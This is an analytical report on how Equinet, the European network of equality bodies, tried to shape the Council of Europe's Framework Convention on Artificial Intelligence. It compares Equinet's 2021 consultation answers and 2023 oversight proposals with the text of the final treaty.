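# Equinet's part in drafting the Council of Europe's Convention on artificial intelligence

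## What Equinet is and what it could do in the negotiations

Equinet is the European network of equality bodies, the public institutions that national laws set up to promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. Between 2021 and 2024 it tried to shape the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although the EU negotiated alongside the states and can also join the treaty.

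According to Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, an overview of its work in this field, the network had 48 members in 2024. The members' legal powers cover private companies as well as public authorities, and they have used these powers in cases about insurance and banking algorithms, access to education, facial recognition and a dating application. The best-known case concerns the Dutch childcare allowances scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Equinet trains its members, lets them compare experience and represents their interests when European institutions write new law, but it does not decide cases itself. It had been working on the EU's AI Act since 2020, so it followed two sets of negotiations at once for most of this period.

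### From CAHAI to the Convention

Two committees worked on the treaty. The first, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), sat from 2019 to 2021 and did only preparatory work. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, had instructed CAHAI to consult widely and examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI produced a feasibility study and then, in December 2021, a paper on the possible elements of such a framework (the elements document).

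Equinet had no place in CAHAI. The Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021), a factsheet from April of that year, lists 129 representatives from 47 member states (then including Russia), six observer states, 24 of the organisation's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. One of the 17 was the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which later issued a joint statement with Equinet. Equinet is also missing from the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2021) for CAHAI's last plenary, held by videoconference from 30 November to 2 December. ENNHRI is the only organisation listed there under "Observers", but no representative is named, so it apparently had a right to attend that it did not use on that occasion. Equinet took part in this stage from outside, by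 answering the 2021 public consultation.

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, the Gender Equality Commission and the steering committee on anti-discrimination, all Council of Europe bodies, were also advocates for equality. All three had people at CAHAI's last plenary and at the negotiations in April 2023. Any attempt to trace an equality provision in the treaty back to Equinet has to account for their possible influence.

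The second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and negotiated the treaty. Equinet asked to join it as an observer, which may attend plenary meetings, speak and submit text, but has no vote. At its 3rd plenary, from 11 to 13 January 2023, the CAI heard four candidates and admitted them all: Equinet, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), Digitale Gesellschaft Switzerland and the World Federalist Movement / Institute of Global Policy (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report*, 2023).

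The CAI admitted Equinet as an observer in January 2023, rather late in the drafting. The committee had already met twice, and its Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, and the Secretariat had prepared a "Zero Draft" of the treaty and then a revised version. The revision took account of comments that delegations and observers had made before and during the 2nd plenary in September 2022. If Equinet's views influenced that text, they must have done so through the CAHAI stage or through others who shared them. But the wording was still open, because the January plenary accepted the Revised Zero Draft only as a basis for work, and no delegation gave up its position on the substance. The committee aimed to finish in the autumn of 2023 but settled the text in March 2024, fourteen months after admitting Equinet. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention that May.

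### How an observer's proposal could reach the text

The CAI divided the work between its plenary, which all members, participants and observers could attend, and a Drafting Group, which it created in September 2022 to write the treaty text between plenary sessions. Only potential Parties, meaning states that could become bound by the treaty and the EU, could sit in the Drafting Group, so other organisations were excluded. Because the treaty was to be open to countries outside Europe, non-member states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could take part.

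In January 2023 the Chair explained how observers would nevertheless contribute. For a proposal from Equinet, the steps were these:

1. Equinet comments on a draft chapter at or before a plenary meeting and proposes wording.
2. The Drafting Group meets straight after the plenary and redrafts the chapter, without Equinet in the room.
3. Within a few days every participant in the plenary receives the new draft, with reasons for the changes.
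4. Equinet can comment and propose wording again, up to and during the next plenary, after which the Drafting Group returns to the text.

The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the 4th plenary, from 1 to 3 February, describes nearly the whole cycle. The Drafting Group had prepared the treaty's final clauses after the January meeting. The plenary discussed them, including how many signatures the treaty would need to enter into force, and agreed amendments. The Drafting Group then rewrote the clauses in light of those amendments and written comments from individual delegations. The plenary also commented on the preamble and on the chapter about follow-up and cooperation. This chapter was closer to Equinet's concerns because one of its draft articles dealt with supervisory authorities, whose functions and mandate delegations wanted to clarify or amend. The Drafting Group reworked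 the chapter and asked the Secretariat to circulate the result, with explanations, before the April plenary. Equinet and ENNHRI's joint statement that spring also dealt with oversight.

Observers could regularly propose wording, but they could not defend it while the Drafting Group was choosing between alternatives, or offer a compromise when a delegation objected. They also had no vote, so they could not hold up a text they disliked. In practice, an observer's proposal needed a government willing to argue for it inside the group. The Chair promised to explain the changes that the Drafting Group proposed, but made no such promise about suggestions that the group left out. An observer whose wording was dropped might never learn whether a state had opposed it or nobody had raised it.

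### The dispute over the Drafting Group

Other organisations had already written to the Chair before the January plenary to object to this arrangement: AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs (CINGO, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe), Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. Equinet was not among them. It was still a candidate, and the agenda listed working methods before the hearing of candidates.

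The six complained of "having been excluded" from the drafting. They asked the committee to give observers places in the Drafting Group or at least let them watch it work. When their representatives spoke, they pressed for the second option, which they called passive participation, and CINGO cited its special status with the Council of Europe. Delegations from four member states, which the Council of Europe did not name, supported letting non-state actors observe the drafting more closely.

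Schneider replied that the committee had already decided that the Drafting Group would consist of potential Parties, and that it was up to the voting members whether to revise that decision. He accepted that openness mattered and that the Council of Europe customarily involves outside groups in treaty negotiations, but he did not think this custom opened every step and every discussion to everyone. He recalled that civil society, academics and industry had taken an extensive part in CAHAI's work, and he argued that moving from plenary to drafting and back to plenary would keep the process inclusive. The committee noted the concerns, upheld its earlier decision and endorsed the Chair's working methods.

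The Chair's answer deals better with the complaint about information than with the complaint about influence. Under his scheme, observers would see each new draft and know why it had changed, but only after the potential Parties had worked out a version among themselves, when the text is presumably harder to reopen. The smaller request is harder to judge. Silent observers would not have taken any decision away from governments, but delegations may speak less freely when others can hear them bargain.

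There was soon some basis for that worry. Schneider opened the February plenary by calling recent breaches of confidentiality unacceptable. They included references to the positions of particular delegations, and he said international negotiators need to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". The Secretariat had therefore raised the classification of the committee's papers from "restricted" to "confidential", and it explained the legal consequences to those present. The Council of Europe did not say who was responsible for the breaches, so they are not evidence against the organisations that had signed the letter, but they help explain why governments might want one forum without observers.

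At the same meeting, the CAI told the Secretariat to publish the Revised Zero Draft, so anyone could read the text from which the negotiations started. It was to carry a note that the Chair and the Secretariat had prepared it and that it did not reflect the final outcome of the negotiations. The stricter confidentiality rules were probably still a handicap for Equinet. Its members work in many countries and might have pressed their own governments on particular articles, but such pressure is harder to organise when Equinet's representative may not reveal what is in a confidential draft or which delegation opposes a change. The rules also limit what outsiders can reconstruct now. The reports on these two plenaries summarise the proposals but usually omit who made them.

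### Which plenaries Equinet attended

Equinet says it attended "several plenary sessions" and submitted comments, but it gives only one date. The committee's participant lists supply some of the others. For the 5th plenary, from 19 to 21 April 2023, the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) includes Milla Vidina, a policy officer who coordinates Equinet's work on AI. ENNHRI had two people, one from its secretariat and one from its member Unia. Canada and the European Commission had ten each.

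On its next list, the Council of Europe (2023) recorded Valérie Fontaine for Equinet. Fontaine sat on the network's Executive Board, worked for the French Defender of Rights and moderated Equinet's working group on AI, so this time the plenary included someone from an equality body. Both lists put Equinet under civil society organisations, although its members are public institutions, and ENNHRI under a separate heading for other observers. This made no difference to the Drafting Group, because neither network could sit in it.

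Equinet gives only one date, 14 March 2024, when it delivered a statement of concern to the plenary right after the CAI had unveiled the final text. This was the last plenary of the treaty negotiations, though Equinet calls it the committee's last. The CAI kept meeting afterwards, largely to work on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. The Council of Europe (2024) entered "No representative" beside Equinet's name for the 11th plenary, later in 2024. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) shows that Mariam Rechchad, a policy officer and expert on algorithmic discrimination, took part online for Equinet in the 14th, from 3 to 5 November 2025.

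### The successor committee

That was the CAI's last plenary. As the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established* announced, the Committee of Ministers set up a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) from 1 January 2026. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2025), the CDNET continues the work on HUDERIA. It is also the custodian of the Convention, and follows and promotes signatures and ratifications until the treaty enters into force and the Parties have their own conference. Observers in the CDNET have no vote and pay their own costs. The Committee of Ministers resolution that governed the CAI's procedure also governs the CDNET.

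Observers in the CAI had to apply again to join the CDNET, which handled their requests by written procedure, while newcomers had to present themselves at a hearing. Equinet applied and was admitted. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on the first plenary, held from 15 to 17 April, counts 24 former CAI observers admitted by written procedure, out of 34 organisations in all. Equinet is listed in the report's appendix and on the Council of Europe's public list of observers, its *Civil Society* page. Türkiye objected to one newcomer, the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the committee postponed its decision on that application. Equinet was already taking part by then, and Rechchad again attended online, according to the Council of Europe's list for the meeting.

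## What Equinet asked for in the 2021 consultation

CAHAI opened its public consultation on 30 March 2021 and later extended the deadline from 29 April to 9 May. Only institutions could respond, through an online questionnaire of about fifty questions, mostly multiple choice with some short text boxes. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counts 260 responses, 31% from civil society, 28% from governments and public administrations, 20% from academia and 19% from business.

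The Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*, the web page that announced the consultation, said the drafters would receive a report on the results as a "non-binding support tool". According to the Council of Europe, CAHAI's plenary told two of its working groups in July to take the findings into account.

Equinet submitted its answers on 10 May, a day late, but the Council of Europe still included them in its *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021). They fill about eleven pages, partly because Equinet disputed the premise of several questions before answering them.

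### The argument against ranking risks

CAHAI asked respondents to choose up to three areas, such as justice, welfare or employment, in which AI poses the highest risk to human rights. Equinet ticked "other" and used the space to argue against risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems into classes by risk and sets stricter rules for the higher classes.

Equinet argued that human rights are inalienable, so their protection should not depend on the risk level a regulator assigns to a technology. Each area of use is also associated with particular rights, as courts are with the right to a fair trial. A law that regulates some areas more strictly than others therefore protects some rights more than others, and Equinet considered such a hierarchy untenable. It also argued that legislators cannot list every harmful use in advance, because AI systems keep changing and there was little research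 on their social effects. It wanted one law for all sectors and continuous gathering of evidence about how AI systems affect equality and other rights.

Equinet still accepted that different levels of risk could trigger different compliance duties for developers, deployers and vendors, and different kinds of redress for the people affected. It took this idea from data protection, through the digital rights organisation Access Now. While the EU was negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation, the Working Party 29, a group of EU data protection authorities, objected that people were presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights, when it was only a way to scale compliance duties to risk. On this view, a hospital may have to document much more than a corner shop, but its patients have the same right to see their data as the shop's customers.

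Equinet's worry that ranking sectors would lead to ranking rights has some basis. In its analysis, the Council of Europe secretariat tried to explain why respondents feared AI in courts more than in medicine. It reasoned that an opaque system that helps send someone to prison directly violates the right to a fair trial, whereas a wrong diagnosis does not directly violate the right to health. This may be legally sound, but it comes close to ranking the rights themselves, as Equinet had described.

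Equinet's own answers are harder to reconcile with its argument. CAHAI also asked what should happen to AI systems at different levels of risk, using "risk" to mean how severe the harm would be and "probability" to mean how likely it was.

| Type of AI system | Equinet's answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proven to violate human rights | Ban | Ban (55%) |
| High risk, high probability | Ban | Binding law (52%) |
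| Low risk, high probability | Binding law | Binding law (58%) |
| High risk, low probability | Moratorium | Binding law (61%) |

In this answer, Equinet made a system's permission to operate depend on its level of risk, which goes well beyond adjusting the compliance duties. The fixed options only partly excuse this, since Equinet could have chosen "none of the above".

This weakens the practical objection less than the objection of principle. A regulator can ban a particular system on the evidence without first listing dangerous sectors. Equinet proposed something similar in its 2021 position paper on the EU's AI Act, *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, which would allow rules to differ by risk only after a mandatory equality and human rights impact assessment. But a system's treatment would still depend on its risk level, even if the regulator set that level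 later and with more information. In practice, Equinet was arguing more about when and how to classify AI systems than about whether to do so.

CAHAI made the opposite case that December in the elements document, published as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). It argued that a full impact assessment takes time and resources and that many systems, even in the public sector, pose no threat to anyone's rights, so legal requirements should be proportionate to the risk. Every system would undergo a short initial review and meet basic requirements such as transparency, and would need a new assessment if it was substantially changed or given a new purpose.

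This answers much of Equinet's point about foresight, because each system is classified in its context and the classification can change. The initial review is still a weakness. Some respondents to the consultation wanted fairness judged by comparing a system's results across the affected groups after it had been used. A short review before deployment cannot make that comparison, so a discriminatory system could be classified as low-risk and not receive the assessment that would have exposed it.

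### Equality duties and impact assessments

Equinet's most distinctive request was for mandatory equality duties on the designers, developers and end users of AI. An equality duty is a legal obligation to take active steps towards equality, beyond refraining from discrimination. Equinet cited the laws of the United Kingdom and Ireland as models, and in its Equinet paper on the AI Act it distinguished three types:

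- Preventive duties require public and private organisations to take measures against discrimination and harassment, in employment or in the provision of goods and services.
- Institutional duties require them to promote equality for their employees or for the people who use their services.
- Mainstreaming duties require public authorities to take the promotion of equality into account whenever they make laws, budgets, regulations or policy.

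Equinet wanted all three to apply to AI. An ordinary ban on discrimination is usually enforced once a victim complains, and the victim of an algorithm may never learn that it treated other people better. Under an equality duty, a company that bought software to screen job applicants would itself have to monitor whether the software disadvantaged, say, older or disabled candidates.

Equinet linked these equality duties to compulsory equality and human rights impact assessments, which it wanted in companies as well as the public sector. Monitoring under the duties would supply the data for the assessments. Equinet called equality duties "provenly effective" but cited no evidence in its reply. The best-known duties in the UK and Ireland apply to public authorities, so extending them to every private developer would be a larger step than Equinet's comparison implied.

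### Registers, refusal and bans

Equinet also proposed public registers to help people notice the AI systems that authorities use or that anyone operates in public spaces. It wanted people to have a right to refuse to be subjected to an AI system and to reach the same result another way. Without that alternative, someone might be able to refuse an automated benefits check only by giving up the benefit, and so would have no real choice.

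Equinet also asked for a ban on biometric uses, including facial recognition, whose objective violates equality or other human rights. That general wording would achieve little by itself, because a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Equinet's examples are more useful: predictive policing, all biometric mass surveillance, and the automated recognition of sensitive traits such as gender identity, race and disability.

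Equinet only "rather" agreed with a complete ban on facial recognition in public spaces, while 35% of respondents agreed fully. Its choice of "rather" is poor evidence of how strongly it felt, because it gave the same answer to eleven statements in a row. One of these was that states should establish public oversight of AI, which Equinet supported at length elsewhere in its reply.

### Liability and enforcement

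Equinet wanted developers and deployers to bear the burden of proof, so that people who had suffered harm would not have to explain the workings of a system they could not inspect. It also proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault, and compulsory insurance. Insurance would spread the cost of unpredictable failures and make victims more likely to receive their money. Liability would depend on how far each party could contain the risk, with developers and deployers carrying most of it and distributors and end users less. Equinet also wanted to prevent companies from using trade secrets or intellectual property to withhold information a claimant needed.

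Equinet did not explain how these proposals fit together. Strict liability already removes the need to prove fault, so the reversed burden of proof would presumably apply to whether the system discriminated and whether it caused the harm. The secretariat found the idea of shifting the burden in several replies to the consultation, especially for cases of discrimination.

In these cases, Equinet wanted input from equality bodies to be mandatory wherever liability depended on equality. Consumer and data protection authorities would assess the other kinds of harm, and the process would end with a single coordinated assessment. More generally, Equinet wanted the treaty to require formal, properly funded cooperation between the regulators that supervise AI and existing human rights regulators, including equality bodies. It argued that equality bodies can have powers to investigate, make binding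 decisions and bring cases to court. It also proposed training in equality law for developers, permanent channels for hearing from people whom AI had harmed, and equality conditions on any Council of Europe funding for AI development.

Equinet completely disagreed that self-regulation by companies is sufficient to prevent human rights violations, as did 54% of respondents. When asked to name the most efficient instrument of self-regulation, it answered with its own suggestion of continuous due diligence with impact assessments and equality duties. Equinet treated these as legal obligations elsewhere in its reply, so they were hardly a form of self-regulation.

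### The borrowed guide and the members' replies

Equinet based some of these requests on an answering guide for the consultation by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, which it credited. The requests for public registers and a right to refuse follow the guide (ECNL, 2021) almost word for word, and the sanctions for neglecting due diligence are close to it. The guide does not include equality duties, compulsory insurance or the role for equality bodies. Equinet also refused to rank areas of use, whereas ECNL advised respondents to select justice, law enforcement and border control as the riskiest. ECNL preferred a definition of AI based on automated decision-making. Equinet rejected that definition as vague and too broad, and favoured a general, technologically neutral one.

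Equinet also wrote *Supporting points for future engagement with CoE on regulating AI* to help national equality bodies take part in this consultation and later ones. Equinet's reply to CAHAI contains phrases such as "Equinet recommends selecting Option 2", which apparently came from a text addressed to members.

Equinet's members did not all argue the same way. Malta's National Commission for the Promotion of Equality replied on 15 April, well before Equinet did, and its answers are in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (N to Z)* (2021). It selected justice, public administration and social media as the riskiest areas, without objecting to the question. Its main concerns were gender stereotypes in data and algorithms, unrepresentative data and the shortage of women in the field. It rejected self-regulation as firmly as Equinet did and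 also wanted a ban where risk and probability were both high, but it preferred binding law to a moratorium where the probability was low. It did not answer the questions about legal gaps and the content of a liability regime.

The Danish Institute for Human Rights, another Equinet member, selected justice, law enforcement and national security. It proposed that systems proven to violate human rights could be corrected, and banned only if correction was impossible. It also reused passages from ECNL's guide, so similar wording in different replies may come from a common source rather than from organisations reaching the same view separately. Equinet, as a network, argued against risk classes, but neither of these two members did so in its reply.

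### What the elements document contained

CAHAI adopted the elements document at its last plenary, which ended on 2 December 2021. It recommended a binding treaty covering AI in every sector, with additional instruments for particular fields. Several of its recommendations overlap with Equinet's requests.

| Equinet's request | CAHAI's recommendation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Equality duties | Provisions on equal treatment, non-discrimination, gender equality and vulnerable groups, but no equality duty on developers or users | Partial |
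| Compulsory impact assessments in both sectors | Initial review of every system, and a full assessment only where there are clear signs of risk | Partial |
| Public registers | Registers of public-sector systems, in a binding or non-binding instrument | Close |
| Right to refuse AI | Right to choose a human in addition to or instead of AI when a decision affects legal rights or significant interests, with exceptions | Close |
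| Reversed burden of proof, strict liability, insurance | Further study of whether Parties need a common approach to civil liability | None |
| Formal cooperation with equality bodies | Consideration of independent, well-resourced supervisory authorities, with no mention of equality bodies | Weak |

CAHAI was as ambitious as Equinet on private companies, repeatedly recommending that the treaty apply to both public and private actors. It also wanted people to have an effective remedy before a national authority against decisions made or informed by AI, and a right to human review in the public sector, subject to exceptions.

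CAHAI was more cautious than Equinet about bans. It recommended that the treaty allow a ban or moratorium on systems with an unacceptable risk, and drew attention to biometric systems that identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, and to social scoring that determines access to essential services. It said that states should consider a ban only when no other feasible measure would work as well, and that they should be able to lift it if the risk fell. Equinet had asked for its biometric bans without these conditions.

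CAHAI excluded national defence because it lies outside the Council of Europe's remit under its Statute. It left open whether the treaty could cover national security and technology with both civilian and military uses, and recommended considering this further. Equinet had not addressed national security in its reply, although its demand for a law covering all sectors implied that the treaty should cover it.

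Equinet's clearest defeat was over risk. CAHAI recommended risk classes such as "low", "high" and "unacceptable", with duties to match. In *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), its reading of the consultation results, ECNL had inferred a strong preference for a human rights-based approach because most respondents chose human rights impact assessments among their preferred mechanisms. That inference is weak, since CAHAI combined such assessments with risk classes without difficulty. The secretariat had also recorded a call from respondents for a risk-based approach.

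None of the matches shows that Equinet changed the document. CAHAI wrote that it had taken the consultation into account, but it credited no respondent. Registers and a way to opt out also appeared in ECNL's guide and in other replies. ECNL had direct access to the drafting because it represented the Conference of INGOs in CAHAI. The Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission and its anti-discrimination committee had also answered the consultation.

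### First reactions

The next day, AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis, all civil society groups involved in CAHAI, wrote in ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the recommendations "fall far short of what is needed". They accused many member states of intending to narrow the scope of any future treaty and weaken the safeguards for people harmed by AI, but praised the Council of Europe for letting some organisations participate meaningfully. Equinet, which had no seat in CAHAI, did not sign the statement.

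The groups did not say which recommendations they found inadequate, so their verdict is hard to check against the text. The text left the question of national security open and attached conditions to bans, which fits the complaint. Its coverage of private companies does not fit, but the groups were also describing what they had heard states say, and those statements were a better guide to the coming negotiations than the recommendations were.

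In their joint statement of spring 2023, ENNHRI and Equinet (2023) cited the elements document as one of the sources for their proposed amendments, because by then they considered the draft treaty's safeguards insufficient. When Equinet (2024) looked back on its contributions since CAHAI, it listed comprehensive scope, independent oversight and strong safeguards for those affected, but not the argument against risk classes, which had taken up much of its 2021 reply.

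## The 2023 proposals for independent oversight

The CAI discussed Chapter VII of the draft treaty at the first plenary after it admitted Equinet, in February 2023. The chapter covered oversight by national authorities, which would check compliance in each country, and by an international body, in which the Parties would follow up the treaty together.

### What the January draft provided

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) had three short paragraphs on national supervision. Each Party would establish or designate supervisory authorities, give them enough money and trained staff, and make sure they were independent and impartial. Their main task would be to check that developers and users of AI assessed the risks of their systems and acted on the results.

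The draft listed no powers for these authorities, so a state could have set up an independent, well-funded authority that had no right to demand a document from a company. Elsewhere, the draft required "effective redress mechanisms" for people harmed by AI, but it did not require the supervisory authorities to hear their complaints, and it did not mention equality bodies.

The international body was a "Consultation of the Parties". The Council of Europe's Secretary General would convene it when necessary, or whenever the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asked. The Parties could exchange information, propose improvements and amendments, and give opinions on how to interpret the treaty. The draft did not require them to report on what they had done, and it gave outside experts no role.

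Equinet commented on both levels of oversight at the February plenary, according to *Safeguarding equality in Europe*, its account of its work that spring. The Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records that delegations there proposed clarifying the international body's name, composition and functions. These subjects overlap with Equinet's comments, but the report names no observer, so the overlap is not evidence that Equinet influenced the proposals.

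Equinet and ENNHRI then proposed changes to Chapter VII in their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, written on behalf of more than 60 public bodies in over 40 European states. The statement apparently responds to the Drafting Group's new version of the chapter, because it welcomes provisions that the January draft did not contain, such as a clause leaving the powers of other authorities intact. The two networks drew on the elements document, the proposed EU AI Act and Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty.

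### Powers for national authorities

ENNHRI and Equinet wanted national authorities to have adequate resources and to be independent formally and in practice. They recommended that the treaty's explanatory report spell out what independence requires, as Convention 108+ does for data protection authorities. The drafters could also use the standards for independent bodies in a 2021 Council of Europe recommendation on national human rights institutions and in a recommendation on equality bodies from the Council's anti-racism commission.

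They then set out the minimum powers an authority should have. It should be able to:

- investigate and intervene;
- handle complaints from individuals;
- issue decisions;
- impose administrative sanctions where appropriate.

These powers depend on each other. Someone who suspects that an algorithm wrongly refused them a benefit can rarely prove it alone, so a right to complain is of little use unless the authority can investigate and then issue decisions that the organisation must follow. ENNHRI and Equinet argued that without these powers an authority could not enforce the treaty's own rules on accountability and redress. They pointed out that Convention 108+ already took this approach, and that the EU governments' common position on the AI Act linked a complaints mechanism to the national supervisory authorities.

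The authorities would also need access to all necessary information, including source code, under strict duties of confidentiality. This would have answered the usual objection that disclosure exposes trade secrets, because the code would go to a regulator, not the public. But ENNHRI and Equinet asked for this to be included only in the explanatory report, which helps to interpret a treaty but does not bind the Parties. A company could therefore have refused to hand over its source code on the grounds that the treaty did not mention such access.

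An authority would often need a program's training data and past results as well as its source code. A program that ranks job applicants may contain no reference to sex or ethnicity and still disadvantage one group because of the data it learned from. The broader phrase "all necessary information" would presumably cover both the data and the results.

### Why equality bodies wanted coordination

Many equality bodies could already take complaints or investigate discrimination. ENNHRI and Equinet said a new AI authority would work in "the same institutional space", and warned of duplicated work, fragmented supervision and inconsistent results.

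Suppose a woman complains to an equality body about an employer's recruitment software while the AI authority is examining the same product. The AI authority may have the technical documents, and the equality body may have experience in judging whether a difference in results amounts to unlawful discrimination. If they do not talk to each other, the AI authority could find the software compliant on technical grounds, and the employer could use that finding against the woman's complaint.

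ENNHRI and Equinet therefore asked for guaranteed access to information, in addition to general cooperation, and for a duty to inform and consult whenever a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law came to light. The equality body would then learn about the software from the AI authority without having to wait for a victim to come forward.

They also wanted to protect their own independence, so they welcomed the clause preserving other authorities' powers. Without it, a state might have made the new authority the lead regulator for everything involving AI, and an equality body might then have needed that authority's agreement before acting on an algorithmic case. They were also content for a state to designate an existing equality body or human rights institution as its supervisory authority instead of creating a new one.

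Finally, they wanted supervisory authorities to involve civil society, independent experts and people affected by AI. States would have to consult such groups before choosing or creating an authority.

### A committee that could monitor states

By this stage the negotiators were calling the international body a "Conference of the Parties". ENNHRI and Equinet preferred "Committee of Parties", the term used in the elements document and, they argued, in other binding Council of Europe treaties. Changing the name alone would have had no effect, because the body's strength depended on who sat in it and what it could do.

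The proposals' membership rules followed Convention 108+, under which a Party's representative may come from its government or its supervisory authority. A state could have sent the people who handled complaints, but they would not have been guaranteed a seat, since the government could still have chosen a diplomat. Council of Europe states that had not joined the treaty could have attended as observers.

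The proposal for a standing subgroup to advise the committee went further. The subgroup would have brought together experts from equality bodies and national human rights institutions with AI researchers, developers, civil society and organisations representing people affected by AI. This would have given equality bodies a permanent way to contribute to the treaty's follow-up, whatever their governments thought of them.

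The most consequential request was for the committee to have the power to monitor and report on each Party's compliance. For example, if a state had given its authority no investigators, the committee could have examined the problem and named the state. Under the January draft, the Parties could identify problems with the treaty, but nobody was responsible for examining individual states.

### What the Convention contains

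The final articles meet several of the requests in general terms and drop most of the details.

| Proposed in 2023 | Adopted in 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent national authorities with adequate resources | Independent and impartial "mechanisms" with the necessary powers, expertise and resources (Article 26) | Close, but a unit inside a government body may qualify |
| Powers to investigate, hear complaints, decide and sanction | "Necessary powers" (Article 26) | No minimum list |
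| Access to information, including source code | No specific rule in Article 26 or its commentary | Left to national law |
| Duty to inform and consult equality bodies | Measures, "where practicable", to promote cooperation with existing human rights structures (Article 26) | Cooperation without a duty to consult |
| Committee open to supervisory authorities | Conference made up of the Parties' representatives (Article 23) | Each Party chooses whom to send |
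| Standing expert subgroup | Cooperation with stakeholders, public hearings and possible use of experts (Article 23) | No permanent group or reserved places |
| Power to monitor and report on compliance | Each Party reports within two years of joining, then periodically (Article 24) | States report on themselves |

In December 2023 the draft still contained a right to complain to the oversight mechanism, in brackets because it was not agreed. The final treaty refers more generally to complaints to "competent authorities". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that these may include the oversight mechanisms. A state can therefore comply by directing complaints to a different authority or a court. The report adds that public interest organisations may sometimes complain too if national law allows it.

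The reporting duty was not in the January draft and was still missing in December 2023, so the negotiators must have added it in the last months of the negotiations. Each Party has to describe how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private actors, in a format the Conference decides. The Conference may also identify problems and make non-binding recommendations, which the Council of Europe says Parties should take into account in good faith. This allows some scrutiny, but Article 23 gives the Conference no express power to investigate a state or rule that it has broken the treaty.

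The Conference could still give equality bodies a larger role through its rules of procedure. But it must adopt these rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so one Party's sustained objection could block this.

### How the wording changed

Most of the changes can be dated from the drafts, but it is harder to tell who proposed them. In April 2023 the plenary discussed how stakeholders might take part in the Conference and compared two options for national supervision, covering tasks, powers and consultation. The Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) does not reproduce the two options or attribute any suggestion to Equinet or ENNHRI.

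In June the committee asked its Chair to prepare a new draft based on the discussions and comments so far. It also planned informal meetings of the Drafting Group for the rest of the year. It let observers send the group written comments on the issues it would examine, according to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023).

The Chair's draft appeared in July as the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). It replaced "national supervisory authorities" with "effective oversight mechanisms" and extended their task to all obligations under the treaty. It also introduced the paragraph on cooperation with existing human rights structures, which remained almost unchanged in the final treaty. An asterisk marked the whole article as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed.

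If Equinet influenced any part of Chapter VII, it was most likely the cooperation paragraph. The paragraph resembles the joint statement, and the Chair was supposed to use the comments he had received. But delegations and other Council of Europe bodies could have suggested the same thing, and no published record connects the paragraph to Equinet or ENNHRI.

### Why states kept their flexibility

The Council of Europe explained that all Parties already had regulators and other supervisory mechanisms for human rights in various sectors. Article 26 therefore lets each state extend the work of existing bodies, redistribute their functions or create new ones. The bodies must be independent, which means having "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant parts of the executive and legislature. This wording is meant to fit different legal systems.

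Governments also wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join, and delegations repeated this aim when they discussed Chapter VII in February 2023. Eleven non-member states took part in the drafting. The Council of Europe cites the goal of attracting as many states as possible to explain a special clause for federal countries, but not to explain Article 26. The goal probably influenced oversight as well, because requiring a European-style regulator would have been an obstacle for countries that divide supervision among ministries, agencies and courts.

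This is a good argument against prescribing one type of institution, but ENNHRI and Equinet accepted one authority or several, new or old, and wanted each country's arrangement to include certain powers. Convention 108+ sets detailed requirements for supervisors and is also open to states worldwide, so openness does not by itself rule out such requirements. The negotiators may still have judged that a list of powers would deter some states from signing, especially those that would need new legislation to let a regulator impose sanctions.

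National flexibility would matter less if the Conference could check how states used it. A Party might give the task to a small unit with advisory powers and call those powers sufficient. The other Parties could question the Party's report, but they have no procedure for deciding that the powers are too weak.

### Which bodies will supervise the Convention

The treaty does not require any state to choose its equality body as an oversight mechanism. The Council of Europe names equality bodies, data protection authorities and national human rights institutions as specialised bodies that may share oversight, and expects states to promote cooperation between them. An equality body might therefore have an oversight role in one country and only work with the responsible authority in another.

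Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, expects equality bodies to play a pivotal role in governing AI. This forecast concerns AI governance generally and does not show that states have designated them under Article 26. The missing right to information matters because, according to Xenidis, equality bodies struggle to investigate when public administrations do not disclose which systems they use. In France, civil society groups that requested details of a system for scoring welfare recipients received source code only for earlier models, along with redacted lists of variables.

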